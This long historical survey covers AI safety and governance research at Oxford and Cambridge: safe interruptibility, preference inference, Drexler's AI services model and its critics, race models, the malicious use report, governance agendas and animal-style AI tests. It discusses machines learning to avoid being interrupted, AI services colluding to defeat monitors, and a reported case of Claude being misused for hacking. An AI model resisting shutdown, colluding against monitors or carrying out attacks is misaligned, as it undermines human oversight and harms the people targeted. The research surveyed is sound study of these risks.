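Newspapers reported that Google had built a "big red button" to stop dangerous AI. The phrase comes from the paper's abstract, but the paper does not describe a finished device. The hard part of making such a button is training the machine so that pressing the button does not teach it to avoid being stopped. The Future of Humanity Institute described the work more modestly, as exploring a method for interrupting learning systems safely and repeatedly. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, called the paper groundbreaking but treated its subject as one part of corrigibility.

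Other researchers extended the definition of safe interruptibility to groups of machines, which is harder because each machine also learns from how the others behave. Safe interruptibility became the first problem in a published set of small test environments for AI safety.

The 2016 paper left open whether policy-search algorithms, which adjust behaviour directly instead of choosing from a table of values, could easily be made safe. This question became more important when companies later used such methods to train language models. Scheduled interruptions were another open problem. A robot that will be off from two until three every morning needs to anticipate the interruption so that it can finish or secure its work beforehand. Later proposals for shutdown, such as Thornley's, mostly changed what a machine prefers rather than how it learns.

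### Inferring preferences from inconsistent choices

Research on interruptibility assumed a reward function was already given, while Evans worked on how to infer one from people's behaviour. The usual methods treated people's mistakes as random, which does not fit someone who smokes every day but wishes she could quit. A program could predict her smoking perfectly and still be wrong about what she values.

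Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled false beliefs and inconsistency over time as two sources of such mistakes. They modelled the inconsistency with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k set to 1 and time measured in days, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 feels like $55. But $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44 and $100 in 30 days like $3.23, so she plans to wait for the $110. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100. Psychologists have used the same model to explain procrastination, since an unpleasant task seems much worse if it has to be done today than if it is due next week.

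Their main example is about temptation. Alice sets out by the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and goes in. Another branch of the same shop was closer to where she started, so going to this one was a poor choice whether she wanted donuts or the café. A standard model can explain this only as random error.

An example with invented numbers shows what can be inferred with the hyperbolic model instead. Suppose a donut is worth 6 to Alice and a café meal is worth 14, and the nearer donut shop is three steps away, the second four and the café six. At the start, the nearest donut feels like 6/4 = 1.5 and the café like 14/7 = 2, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the second shop, the donut feels like 6 and the café, now two steps away, like 14/3, or about 4.7, so she goes in. She would have taken this route for any café value between 10.5 and 18. A program that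 accounts for hyperbolic discounting can therefore infer that she values the café more than the donut, but not by enough to pass the donut shop once she is at its door.

Economists would call Alice naive because she does not foresee her own weakness. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated. She knows she would give in at the donut shop, so she takes a longer route that avoids it.

Evans and colleagues wrote these agents as short computer programs and used Bayes' rule to work backwards from behaviour. For each possible combination of preferences, beliefs, discounting and randomness, the algorithm calculates how likely an agent with that combination was to take the observed route. It can retain several explanations for the same route. If a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, for example, she may have been avoiding donuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop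 was shut.

### Comparison with human judges

The researchers then asked people to interpret the same routes. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the area and had gone to the café before. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In the second, 71 people wrote their own explanations without being given this background. They mentioned mistaken beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The algorithm ranked the same three types of explanation highest.

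In the third experiment, 50 participants saw someone eat at the donut chain twice and go to the café once, by the long route. A model that doesn't allow for inconsistency infers that this person prefers donuts. The new model gave a 59% probability that she prefers the café, and 54% of the participants thought she did.

This is weak support for the model. The reported margin of error on the human figure is 7 points, so the judges may have been evenly split. Agreement with human judges also shows only that the algorithm's inferences resemble people's, and people can misread one another. Evans and colleagues listed a better standard of comparison and more realistic settings than a small grid as priorities for later work.

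Later research moved away from writing each bias into a program by hand. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) cites the Oxford paper and examines whether a machine could also learn the biases. *Human irrationality* (2021) argues that irrationality can help with inferring rewards as well as hinder it. Beth's detour is an example, since a perfectly consistent person would walk straight past the donut shop and give no sign that it tempted her.

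In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that when people discount hyperbolically, their behaviour generally does not reveal enough about their preferences to determine which policy would be best for them, even with an accurate model of this bias. A machine would need other evidence, such as what people say they want.

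### Superintelligence as a set of services

Armstrong and Evans studied single agents, as had Bostrom in *Superintelligence*. Drexler, an engineer known for his ideas about nanotechnology, thought the single agent was a misleading picture of advanced AI. He shared his reasons in online documents from December 2016 to November 2018, which FHI published together as *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019).

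He argues that if AI can gradually automate every human task, it can automate the tasks that make up AI research, such as searching for better network designs and testing them. Each improvement speeds up the next. This could produce an intelligence explosion across many tools and laboratories, without any program having to rewrite itself.

One task AI could take over is building new AI services. A client would describe a need, and the system would ask questions, suggest designs, test them and monitor the result. Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services". He argued that a collection of services that can produce any new service on request would be generally intelligent, even if no single part of it were.

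Drexler used translation to show why a service could be both very capable and safe. A superb translator might need a deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its task is only to turn one text into another, and a system trained for quality and efficiency would spend its effort only on that. He supported this argument with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, reasoning that if any level of intelligence can serve any goal, a very high level can serve a small goal with a deadline. Such a system gains nothing by collecting resources to use after its deadline.

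Drexler argued that a collection of rational AI services need not behave like one powerful agent, because the services can compete with and criticise one another. He thought that designers could easily disrupt collusion between them. He also expected high-level services to exist before any powerful self-directed agent, and to help control such agents if people built them. His remaining worries were mostly that people might use AI services to attack others, sell addictive products or build dangerous agents.

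### Objections to the services model

Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, welcomed the report because he thought writing about AI risk had become more technical and less interesting since Bostrom's book. Ngo (2019), who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, gave the most detailed criticism in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*. He agreed that AI services might replace people in most intellectual jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. But he thought powerful services would be hard to make safe one by one, while weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

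Ngo argued that many tasks do not divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how separate services would share that work. He added that systems trained as a whole were already beating systems whose parts people had designed. If many services need the same abilities, building those abilities once takes less work.

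Competition might also turn a set of services into an agent. A chief executive who cannot improve on an AI system's advice adds only delay, so a company may remove her and tell the system to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous. A service that assigns work to all the others poses a similar problem, because it needs broad knowledge and must follow plans over long periods. Drexler could break that service into smaller ones too, but Ngo doubted that the result would be competitive.

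### The model beside language models and agents

OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. By 2025, much of what people bought from AI companies did resemble services, including translation, search and programming. Companies trained a model and then sold access to a fixed version, keeping learning separate from use as Drexler had described.

But customers were often buying all these services from the same model. Drexler had expected specialised systems, and he later acknowledged that language models had weakened his claim that general agents would be more complicated to build. Ngo's argument about shared abilities held up better. The cost of training a general model can be spread over thousands of uses, and a developer can turn that model into an agent by giving it tools and a memory and letting it keep working.

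Drexler still thinks events favour his view. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, written around the end of 2025, he points to systems that combine several models and to "agentic" products that organize work on particular tasks. This description fits an agent that fixes one fault in a program and stops, but not one that a company leaves to pursue a broad goal for weeks. Drexler accepts that people may build machines with open-ended goals, and he now claims that high capability does not require them. This claim is easier to defend than a forecast that nobody would find such machines worth building.

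Drexler's answer to collusion has also become harder to apply. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* relies on competing systems, critics and monitors that are trained differently and can communicate only in limited ways. But an office of AI agents may consist of many copies of one model that have the same blind spots and share a message board. Using models from different companies and restricting their messages would bring the office closer to his design, but make it slower and more expensive to run.

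## Strategy and governance research at Oxford, 2016–2021

While Armstrong and Evans worked on safer designs for AI systems, FHI studied how companies and governments would behave as AI became more powerful. This research became known as AI governance, the study of the institutions, rules and incentives that shape how people build and use AI. Four works did much to define it: a mathematical model of a race between developers, a report on malicious uses of AI, a research agenda, and a study of China's AI strategy.

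### A race to build the first AI

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Carl Shulman contributed while he was a research fellow at MIRI. FHI issued the paper as a technical report in October 2013, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. The model has these parts:

- **n**, the number of teams.
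- **c**, a team's capability, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.
- **s**, the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- **e**, enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 to 1.

Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The enmity e ranges from 0, where teams do not care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

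Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by d, which is less than e. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety below s − d. Its expected payoff would then be just under s − d. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − d, which means s ≤ d/e

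The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses a safety level of d/e, its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, that level is 0.5. The second team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, but it would gain nothing, because it can already expect 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 from losing. With an enmity of 1, losing is worth nothing, and the leader's safety level falls to 0.3. The chance of disaster rises from 50% to 70%, although neither team has become less skilful. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can take every precaution. With more than two teams, d is the gap between the best and the second best.

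### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues compared this case with two others, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which no team knows even its own. They thought this last case was close to the real situation, because AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

Teams that know nothing all choose the same safety level. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than losing. But it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases it has added a risk of ε. The gain and the loss are equal when

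εse/μ = ε/n, which gives s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if μ/(en) is more than 1. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for some sample values:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

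In this model, it is always safest for teams to know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A leader drops most of its precautions when it sees a rival close behind, which cannot happen if it doesn't know its rivals' capabilities. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the other values, as the first two rows show.

Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many rivals. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

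Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims. Merging projects would also reduce the number of teams. They were less sure what to do about information, because secrecy can lower the risk in some conditions but makes trust harder to build, and trust lowers the risk in all conditions.

### Objections to the race model

The model assumes that making AI safer slows its development. A participant in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, doubted this, arguing that a system has to be safe in some respects before it is useful in the real world. They also proposed adding a government regulator. Two Cambridge researchers objected to the language of a race because they thought it could itself be harmful.

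The FHI model also simplifies the race by having each team choose its safety level only once. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds, in which careful teams spend extra resources and move more slowly, to identify when unsafe behaviour harms society. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that people find out about a careless team and refuse to use its product. This gives teams a commercial reason to be careful, which they lack in the FHI model.

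The FHI model also treats safety as something a team can simply choose to have, whereas *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats it as knowledge that researchers gain over time. If developers hurry from one level of capability to the next, researchers have less time to study each level and know less about safety when the next one arrives. A race can then be dangerous even if every team takes every precaution it knows.

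The result about information looks weakest when teams can respond to each other over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and keeping pace with safety research are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends largely on what each firm expects of the other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites Fudenberg and Koh's finding that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. A firm that has agreed to slow down needs to see that its rival is slowing down too. The teams in the FHI model never make such an agreement, so the model leaves out this use of information.

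### Openness and shared profits

Bostrom addressed a practical side of the information problem in a 2017 paper on openness in AI development. Sandberg describes the question as whether sharing research might reduce risk by letting more people contribute or might spread dangerous capabilities. Bostrom thought that openness was mostly good for society in the short term and that developers should probably be open about their safety methods and goals. He worried more about the long-term effects of publishing code and scientific results, because these help rivals catch up. In the race model, if the leader's publications cut its lead from 0.3 to 0.1 when enmity is 1, the level of safety it can maintain also falls from 0.3 to 0.1.

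In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and five colleagues proposed the windfall clause, a promise by an AI company to give away a large share of its profits if they ever became extraordinarily large. The promise has a low expected cost if made early, when no company knows whether it will be the one to pay. The main aim was to spread the benefits of AI across humanity, but the clause could also make a race between AI companies safer, since a firm that expects to share in a rival's success has less reason to fear losing.

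*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examines the proposal with the FHI model. If S is the expected level of safety, each firm's expected payoff before it knows its place in the race is

S/n + (1 − e)S(n − 1)/n

For two firms that know each other's capabilities, with a μ of 2, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 42% to 23% and raises each firm's expected payoff from about 0.29 to 0.58. This calculation leaves out the cost of the donation. It also depends on the firms believing that the winner will pay, and a company rich enough to owe the money might be powerful enough to refuse.

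### The malicious use report

On 19 and 20 February 2017, Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of CSER chaired a workshop in Oxford on the use of AI to cause deliberate harm. FHI, CSER and CFI organised it. The 36 participants included Dylan Hadfield-Menell of CHAI and people from OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft and Google. They heard talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, then discussed possible attacks and defences. A smaller group stayed for the second day and voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and practical.

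Brundage, Avin and colleagues published their conclusions a year later in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Seven of the 26 authors belonged to FHI, four to CSER and three to OpenAI. The others came from universities and from organisations such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, and the security company Endgame. The paper covered only technology that existed or might plausibly exist within five years.

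Their main argument was that AI would remove a trade-off attackers face between reaching many people and being convincing. A criminal can send the same crude email to a million people, but few will believe it. In spear phishing, the criminal studies one victim and writes a convincing personal message, which takes time and skill. A program that does the research and writing could send convincing messages to a million people. The same reasoning applies to any attack limited by a shortage of skilled labour.

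They also expected attacks that no person could carry out unaided, such as imitating someone's voice perfectly or steering every drone in a large swarm, and attacks that exploit flaws in AI systems themselves. An attacker might, for example, make a driverless car misread a stop sign by changing a few pixels in an image of the sign.

The report sorts these threats into three domains of security. Digital security covers attacks on computers, such as automated hacking. Physical security covers harm to people and property, for example from drones or hijacked cars. Political security covers surveillance, propaganda and faked evidence. In one scenario, a bomber hides a bomb in a cleaning robot. The robot joins identical robots at a ministry and cleans with them until it recognises the finance minister, and then the bomb explodes.

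Brundage and colleagues made four recommendations:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers.
- AI researchers should consider misuse when they choose their projects, and should warn the people affected when they foresee a harmful application.
- The field should borrow methods from subjects with more experience of such problems, such as computer security.
- More kinds of people should take part in the discussion.

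The four recommendations are hard to disagree with, and a government could accept them all without changing much. The report's research questions are more specific, and include whether scientists should assess the risks of some results before publishing them, and whether companies should let customers use a powerful system without giving them the system itself. Brundage and colleagues also recommended red teaming, in which an organisation asks experts to attack its systems to find weaknesses. They warned that fear of misuse should not become an excuse for commercial secrecy.

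### Which forecasts came true

Brundage and colleagues described their scenarios as illustrations and gave no probabilities, so nobody can score them the way Open Philanthropy scored its forecasts. Readers can still compare several of their expectations with later events.

According to the report, there was no obvious reason why synthetic speech could not become indistinguishable from a real recording, and this proved right. In 2019 an insurer reported that criminals had used a fake executive's voice to take €220,000 from a British energy company. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with faked colleagues. That January, voters in New Hampshire received telephone calls imitating President Biden's voice that discouraged them from voting in a primary election. It is much harder to tell whether such fakes have changed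 the result of an election, and the report described the effect of automated propaganda on opinion as uncertain.

AI-assisted hacking also arrived, though documented cases took longer. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues knew of no public evidence of an attack that used AI, but 62% of those surveyed at Black Hat, a security conference, expected one within a year. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude model against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the model had done 80% to 90% of the work. If this is right, the case closely matches the 2018 report's argument about skilled labour, but it came more than two years after the five-year period ended.

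The report's predictions about physical attacks have a mixed record. The report predicted a growing gap between cheap attacks and expensive defences, which fits the war in Ukraine, where both sides have used huge numbers of inexpensive drones. But those drones belong mostly to armies, and Brundage and colleagues were especially worried about small groups and individuals. No well-known assassination resembles the report's scenario involving a cleaning robot.

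They also expected developers to restrict access to powerful systems as the dangers became clearer. Many companies now sell the use of their best models while keeping them private, although they also have commercial reasons to do so. Others publish their models for anyone to download.

### Dafoe's research agenda

Brundage and colleagues left out unintended harm, such as harm resulting from a race. Allan Dafoe, who led FHI's new programme on governance, covered both intended and unintended harm. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) distinguished AI safety, which deals with how to build AI, from governance, which deals with the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use it. In a later set of slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, Dafoe (2019) separated two senses of "governance". It can mean any process by which people make and carry out decisions, or a good process,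 which is usually effective, legitimate, inclusive and able to adapt.

In the agenda, Dafoe asks readers to imagine that a leading laboratory expects a big push to give it superhuman ability in areas such as persuasion, hacking or military strategy within 6 to 24 months. It does not know which ability will come first or how to make it safe. Dafoe defined the problem of AI governance as preparing for this situation and for the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI.

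He divided the research into three parts and compared them to planning a new city:

| Part | In a city | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical landscape | The price and strength of steel | What AI could do, how soon, and how much safety would cost |
| AI politics | The conflicting aims of residents, builders and businesses | How governments, companies and the public will compete or cooperate |
| Ideal governance | The best plan for streets, laws and services | Which values and institutions people would choose if they could cooperate |

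The parts depend on one another. For example, two governments cannot agree to limit a dangerous system unless inspectors can recognise one, and whether they can is a technical question. Dafoe expected most projects to involve more than one part.

He named four sources of catastrophe. Rulers might use surveillance and autonomous weapons to make a dictatorship almost impossible to overthrow. AI might tempt a great power to strike first or make a crisis move too fast for people to control. Developers might build superhuman systems whose goals conflict with human values. Finally, competition might gradually force everyone to give up what they value to stay powerful.

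Dafoe cited the FHI race model in support of the third danger, but he also asked whether a race is always more dangerous when the leader has a small lead. He pointed to an economic model in which competition is fiercest when the rivals are far apart.

He also wrote that international agreements are easier when the parties have a strong shared interest and some trust, agree on what counts as compliance and can check it, and have little to gain from cheating and little to lose if the other side cheats. He thought AI met most of these conditions less well than other technologies, but that fear of catastrophe could create a strong shared interest. He considered relations between China and the West cooperative by the standards of earlier arms races.

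An international agency could support an agreement just by setting safety standards, which Dafoe thought feasible and almost certainly worth trying. A stronger agency could also inspect countries and authorise sanctions, or enforce the rules itself. The strongest would have a monopoly on developing the most dangerous AI, much like the one some American officials proposed for nuclear materials in 1946. Dafoe and Waqar Zaidi later studied the failure of that proposal.

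Dafoe warned readers that the agenda could feel like a "firehose" of questions and that it did not rank them. He concentrated on extreme risks because he was writing for people who already gave them priority, including many effective altruists. This makes the agenda a poor guide to problems such as biased hiring software, which was affecting people in 2018, but it was more useful as an overview for newcomers. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours, in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, that almost a dozen people were working with him. His group, the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), still described the field as "in its infancy" in its 2018 annual report.

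### Ding's report on China

Many of the agenda's questions about an international race depended on how strong China was in AI. That March, Jeffrey Ding, a researcher in Dafoe's group, assessed this in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018). He compared China's AI strategy with its earlier plans for science and technology. He also built an index of a country's AI potential from measures of what it needs to succeed, including computer chips, data and talented scientists. China scored 17 and the United States 33, with China ahead only in access to data.

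Simple counts could give a different impression. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Is China Taking the Lead in AI?* reported that China won some 900 patents related to facial recognition in 2017, while the United States won fewer than 150. Ding told the magazine that China's overall position was more complicated. Facial recognition patents are a poor measure of who makes the best chips. An index has a weakness too, because someone has to decide how much each component counts, and a country's position can change quickly.

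Ding also challenged the idea that the central government directs everything, describing ministries, local governments, companies and laboratories that each pursued their own interests. He disputed the common belief that nobody in China discussed AI safety or ethics. In *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong*, he cited a book in which the research institute of Tencent, a large Chinese technology company, called for more awareness of AI safety.

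This correction matters for the race model because American officials who wrongly believe that China is ahead and ignores safety may conclude that they cannot take precautions without falling further behind. But a discussion of safety in a company's book does not show that its engineers, or the Chinese government, act on it.

### Influence on companies and governments

Citations are the easiest form of influence to find. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the race model a decade after the journal published it. The 2021 paper on the windfall clause draws on the model more heavily, reusing its equations. Neither paper is evidence that a company or a government changed its behaviour.

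The best example of possible influence on a company is OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-2 in February 2019. OpenAI at first published only a smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text. A year earlier, the malicious use report had raised the question of whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold their results. Brundage had since joined OpenAI, and he, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei helped write both the report and the GPT-2 announcement. But Clark and Amodei already worked at OpenAI when they worked on the report, so they may have brought the idea to Oxford rather than taken it from there.

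Amodei later became chief executive of Anthropic. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* recounts that in September 2026 he called for companies to slow AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Dafoe had thanked him in 2018 as one of the people who contributed most to the agenda, so he knew this research well. But he had also worked on AI safety for years and could have reached the same view without it.

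There is less evidence about governments. Ding presented his views to a US congressional commission that monitors trade and security relations with China, so its members at least heard his corrections. Sandberg's report includes a photograph, dated 2024, of Bostrom talking with Dragoș Tudorache, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the EU's AI Act. Negotiators had agreed the Act's main terms in December 2023, so a conversation in 2024 came too late to have much effect on them.

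The windfall clause would require more of companies than the other proposals, and no leading AI developer appears to have signed one. Sandberg instead cites the field's growth from one small team at FHI to a network of think tanks and institutes in many countries.

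## Research at the two Cambridge centres, 2016–2021

The race model published by FHI assumes a race is already under way and calculates how dangerous it is. Stephen Cave of CFI and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER worried that talking about a race could help start one. The Cambridge centres gave more attention to how people describe AI, test it and make decisions about it than researchers in Oxford and Berkeley, who spent much of their effort on future machines and how to control them.

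### Calling it a race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* describes three dangers. Talk of a race is harmful even if nobody is racing, because working out how AI can benefit the public takes long discussion among many groups, and people who think they are in a race feel they have no time for it. The talk may also cause a real race, in which developers neglect safety and conflict between countries becomes more likely. If somebody wins that race, they may hold dangerous power over everyone else.

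The Cold War offers a precedent. In the late 1950s American politicians claimed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The Soviet Union had only a handful, but the claim helped to justify a large American build-up. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh were arguing, in effect, that speeches can raise enmity, which the FHI model treats as a fixed number.

They suggested presenting AI as a shared project for the global good. This would do little to restrain a government determined to win. They accepted that some of the competition was real, since companies were competing for a small number of researchers and China had announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI. Their advice is easier for scientists and journalists to follow, since they can at least avoid exaggerating a rival's progress.

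### Present harms and distant ones

In January 2019 the same two researchers published *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They thought it was a mistake for people studying current problems, such as biased software, to work separately from those studying far more capable machines. The technical overlap between near and distant problems was already an argument for CFI's broad programme. Laws and institutions also tend to last, so rules written for today's AI may still apply to its successors.

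But the camps also disagree about priorities. A funder with one post to fill may have to choose between research on biased software and research on human extinction, however much the two subjects have in common. In a 2020 paper on this disagreement, Carina Prunkl of Oxford and Jess Whittlestone of CFI argued that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four questions: how advanced the AI is, how far into the future its effects reach, how certain those effects are and how extreme they are. For instance, a study of how existing face recognition could help a dictatorship last for centuries would be about near-term technology but long-term effects.

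Roytburg and Miller counted conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that safety researchers and ethics researchers still each worked mostly within their own group.

### When principles conflict

By 2019 many companies and governments had published lists of ethical principles for AI, which usually called for fairness, privacy and public benefit. Whittlestone, Rune Nyrup, Anna Alexandrova and Cave examined these lists in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* and thought the principles won wide agreement partly because they were so general.

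Suppose a hospital wants a program to predict which patients will need urgent care. The program will be more accurate if it can learn from everyone's full medical records, but patients will lose some privacy. A list that includes both public benefit and privacy gives the hospital no way to decide how much of one to give up for the other. People may also agree on a word but mean different things by it. One person may think the program is fair if it makes equally few mistakes for men and women, while another may think it is fair if it ignores sex.

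Medical ethics has broad principles too, but doctors also have professional bodies, laws and a long record of past cases to help apply them. AI developers had much less of this. Whittlestone and her colleagues wanted people to name the conflicts openly and study them. A longer report for the Nuffield Foundation, a British charity, described four:

- better services against privacy and personal autonomy;
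- more accurate decisions against fair and equal treatment;
- services tailored to each person against solidarity between citizens;
- convenience against dignity and the chance to develop one's own abilities.

Some conflicts may disappear with better technology. If a program can learn from records without anyone copying them out of the hospital, patients may get accuracy while giving up less privacy. In other cases somebody still has to choose. Naming a conflict makes clear what the choice is and who will lose by it, though it doesn't settle the conflict any more than a list of principles does.

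### Stories about intelligent machines

CFI and the Royal Society ran a series of workshops on how people portray AI and in 2018 published *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*. The report found that popular stories in the English-speaking world tend to show AI leading to paradise or disaster. They also tend to depict AI as robots with human bodies, often exaggeratedly male or female, although most AI is software with no body. The report warned that such stories could distort public debate, since people may argue about robot uprisings and overlook a program that decides who gets a job interview.

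Cave and Kanta Dihal, also of CFI, then sorted some 300 works of fiction and non-fiction by the hopes they express. They paired each hope with a fear:

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Living much longer, or for ever | Losing one's humanity |
| A life free of work | Becoming unnecessary |
| Machines that satisfy every desire | People no longer needing one another |
| Power over enemies | Machines turning on their owners |

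With Kate Coughlan, they put these eight ideas to a representative sample of just over 1,000 people in Britain. Only two, AI making life easier and AI extending life, produced more excitement than concern. A quarter thought AI meant robots. Many felt unable to influence AI's development, which they believed companies and governments controlled.

The survey shows that people were anxious, but it does not establish that stories were the cause. Some may have been worried about their jobs. The researchers' colleagues had also supplied a few of the more frightening stories, including Tallinn's remark about dying in an accident with AI and Hawking's warning at CFI's opening.

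### Testing programs as if they were animals

CFI's project on kinds of intelligence compared machines with animals. In 2019 its researchers ran the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition that tested programs on tasks based on experiments with rats, chicks, apes and other species.

The organisers thought AI researchers often tested programs on tasks too similar to the ones they had practised. Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019), in *The Animal-AI Environment*, illustrated this with two programs that used the same learning algorithm. One practised on mazes with a two-by-two layout, and the other in arenas with walls in random places. Their success rates were:

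| Test | Practised on two-by-two mazes | Practised with random walls |
|---|---|---|
| Two-by-two maze | 99% | 64% |
| Three-by-three maze | 78% | 70% |
| Scrambled maze | 55% | 53% |
| Circular maze | 41% | 39% |

The maze specialist lost nearly all its advantage as the mazes became less familiar. It still did slightly better every time, so the experiment is better evidence of a problem than of a solution.

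In the competition, each program controlled a ball in a fenced, simulated arena 40 times as wide as the ball. The ball could roll forwards or backwards and turn, and the program received images from a single camera. Yellow and green spheres represented food and earned points, but green ones also ended the trial. Red spheres and red patches of floor took away points and ended the trial. The score fell slightly with every step, which rewarded speed. The organisers built the tests from walls, ramps, tubes and boxes, and could simulate darkness by sending the program a black image.

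Some animal experiments had to be adapted for the simulation. To test whether an ape will wait for a better reward, psychologists slowly add food to a bowl that the ape can take at any time. In the arena, green food lay within easy reach while yellow food rolled slowly towards the ball. A program that grabbed the green food at once ended the trial and missed the yellow. When an animal chooses between two dishes, an experimenter can stop the test once it has picked one. The simulation had no experimenter, so the ball started on a platform that it could roll off but not climb back onto.

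Sixty teams took part, according to Crosby, Beyret and colleagues (2020), in *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition*. They could practise in any arena they liked to build but never saw the 900 trials, which were 300 tasks in three versions each. When they submitted a program, they learned only how many trials it had passed. The organisers' website, Animal-AI Olympics, gives the results by task:

| Task | Best entry | Average of the top ten teams |
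|---|---|---|
| Reaching food straight ahead | 9 of 9 | 100% |
| Searching a T-shaped maze | 9 of 9 | 66% |
| Choosing the larger amount of food | 45 of 90 | 43% |
| Waiting for a better reward | 16 of 30 | 34% |
| Finding food that has moved out of sight | 23 of 90 | 9% |
| Using objects as tools | 10 of 90 | 2% |

The result for hidden food was especially poor, since chicks a few days old can look for an object that has gone behind a screen. The best entries passed 50% of the trials on amounts of food, which is weak evidence that they could count. Crosby and colleagues had written a simple program that compared the colours on the left and right of its view and headed for food, and it passed 41% of the same trials, probably because a larger pile fills more of the picture.

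Many programs ignored food in the top half of their view, apparently because they had practised mainly with food on the ground. Denys Makoviichuk's winning program had received a small reward in training for moving upwards, so it looked for ramps. This habit helped in several tests, but it came from Makoviichuk's knowledge of the arena.

### Children, newer programs and language models

Beyret and colleagues had put human performance close to 100%. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues checked this in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022) by giving 40 of the tasks to children aged 6 to 10 as an online game. They compared 52 children with 30 competition entries. The children earned an average of 61% of the available points and the entries 34%. The two groups did about equally well at reaching food in an open arena and choosing between visible rewards. The children did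 better at every other level, though they also struggled with tools.

The programs could usually reach food in an ordinary arena but did much worse when the walls and floor had odd colours. This suggests that they had learned what the arena looked like as well as how to find food. The comparison with the children was imperfect because the children had twice as long for each task, but they had only a short video and some practice rounds to prepare, while the teams had months.

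In *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023), Voudouris, Slater and colleagues tested Dreamer-v3, a newer program that learns a model of its surroundings. They let it practise on one version of every task, an advantage the original entrants did not have, but it would still have come 25th out of 64. It may have needed more practice, as it had trained for 25 million steps and the winner for 70 million.

In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave the same 40 tasks to three language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models steered by writing commands such as "Turn(90)" and saw a new picture only after each set of commands. They passed some of the simplest tasks but did worse than the children and never beat the top ten competition entries. Companies have since released much more capable models, so the scores are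 a poor guide to what language models can do in 2026.

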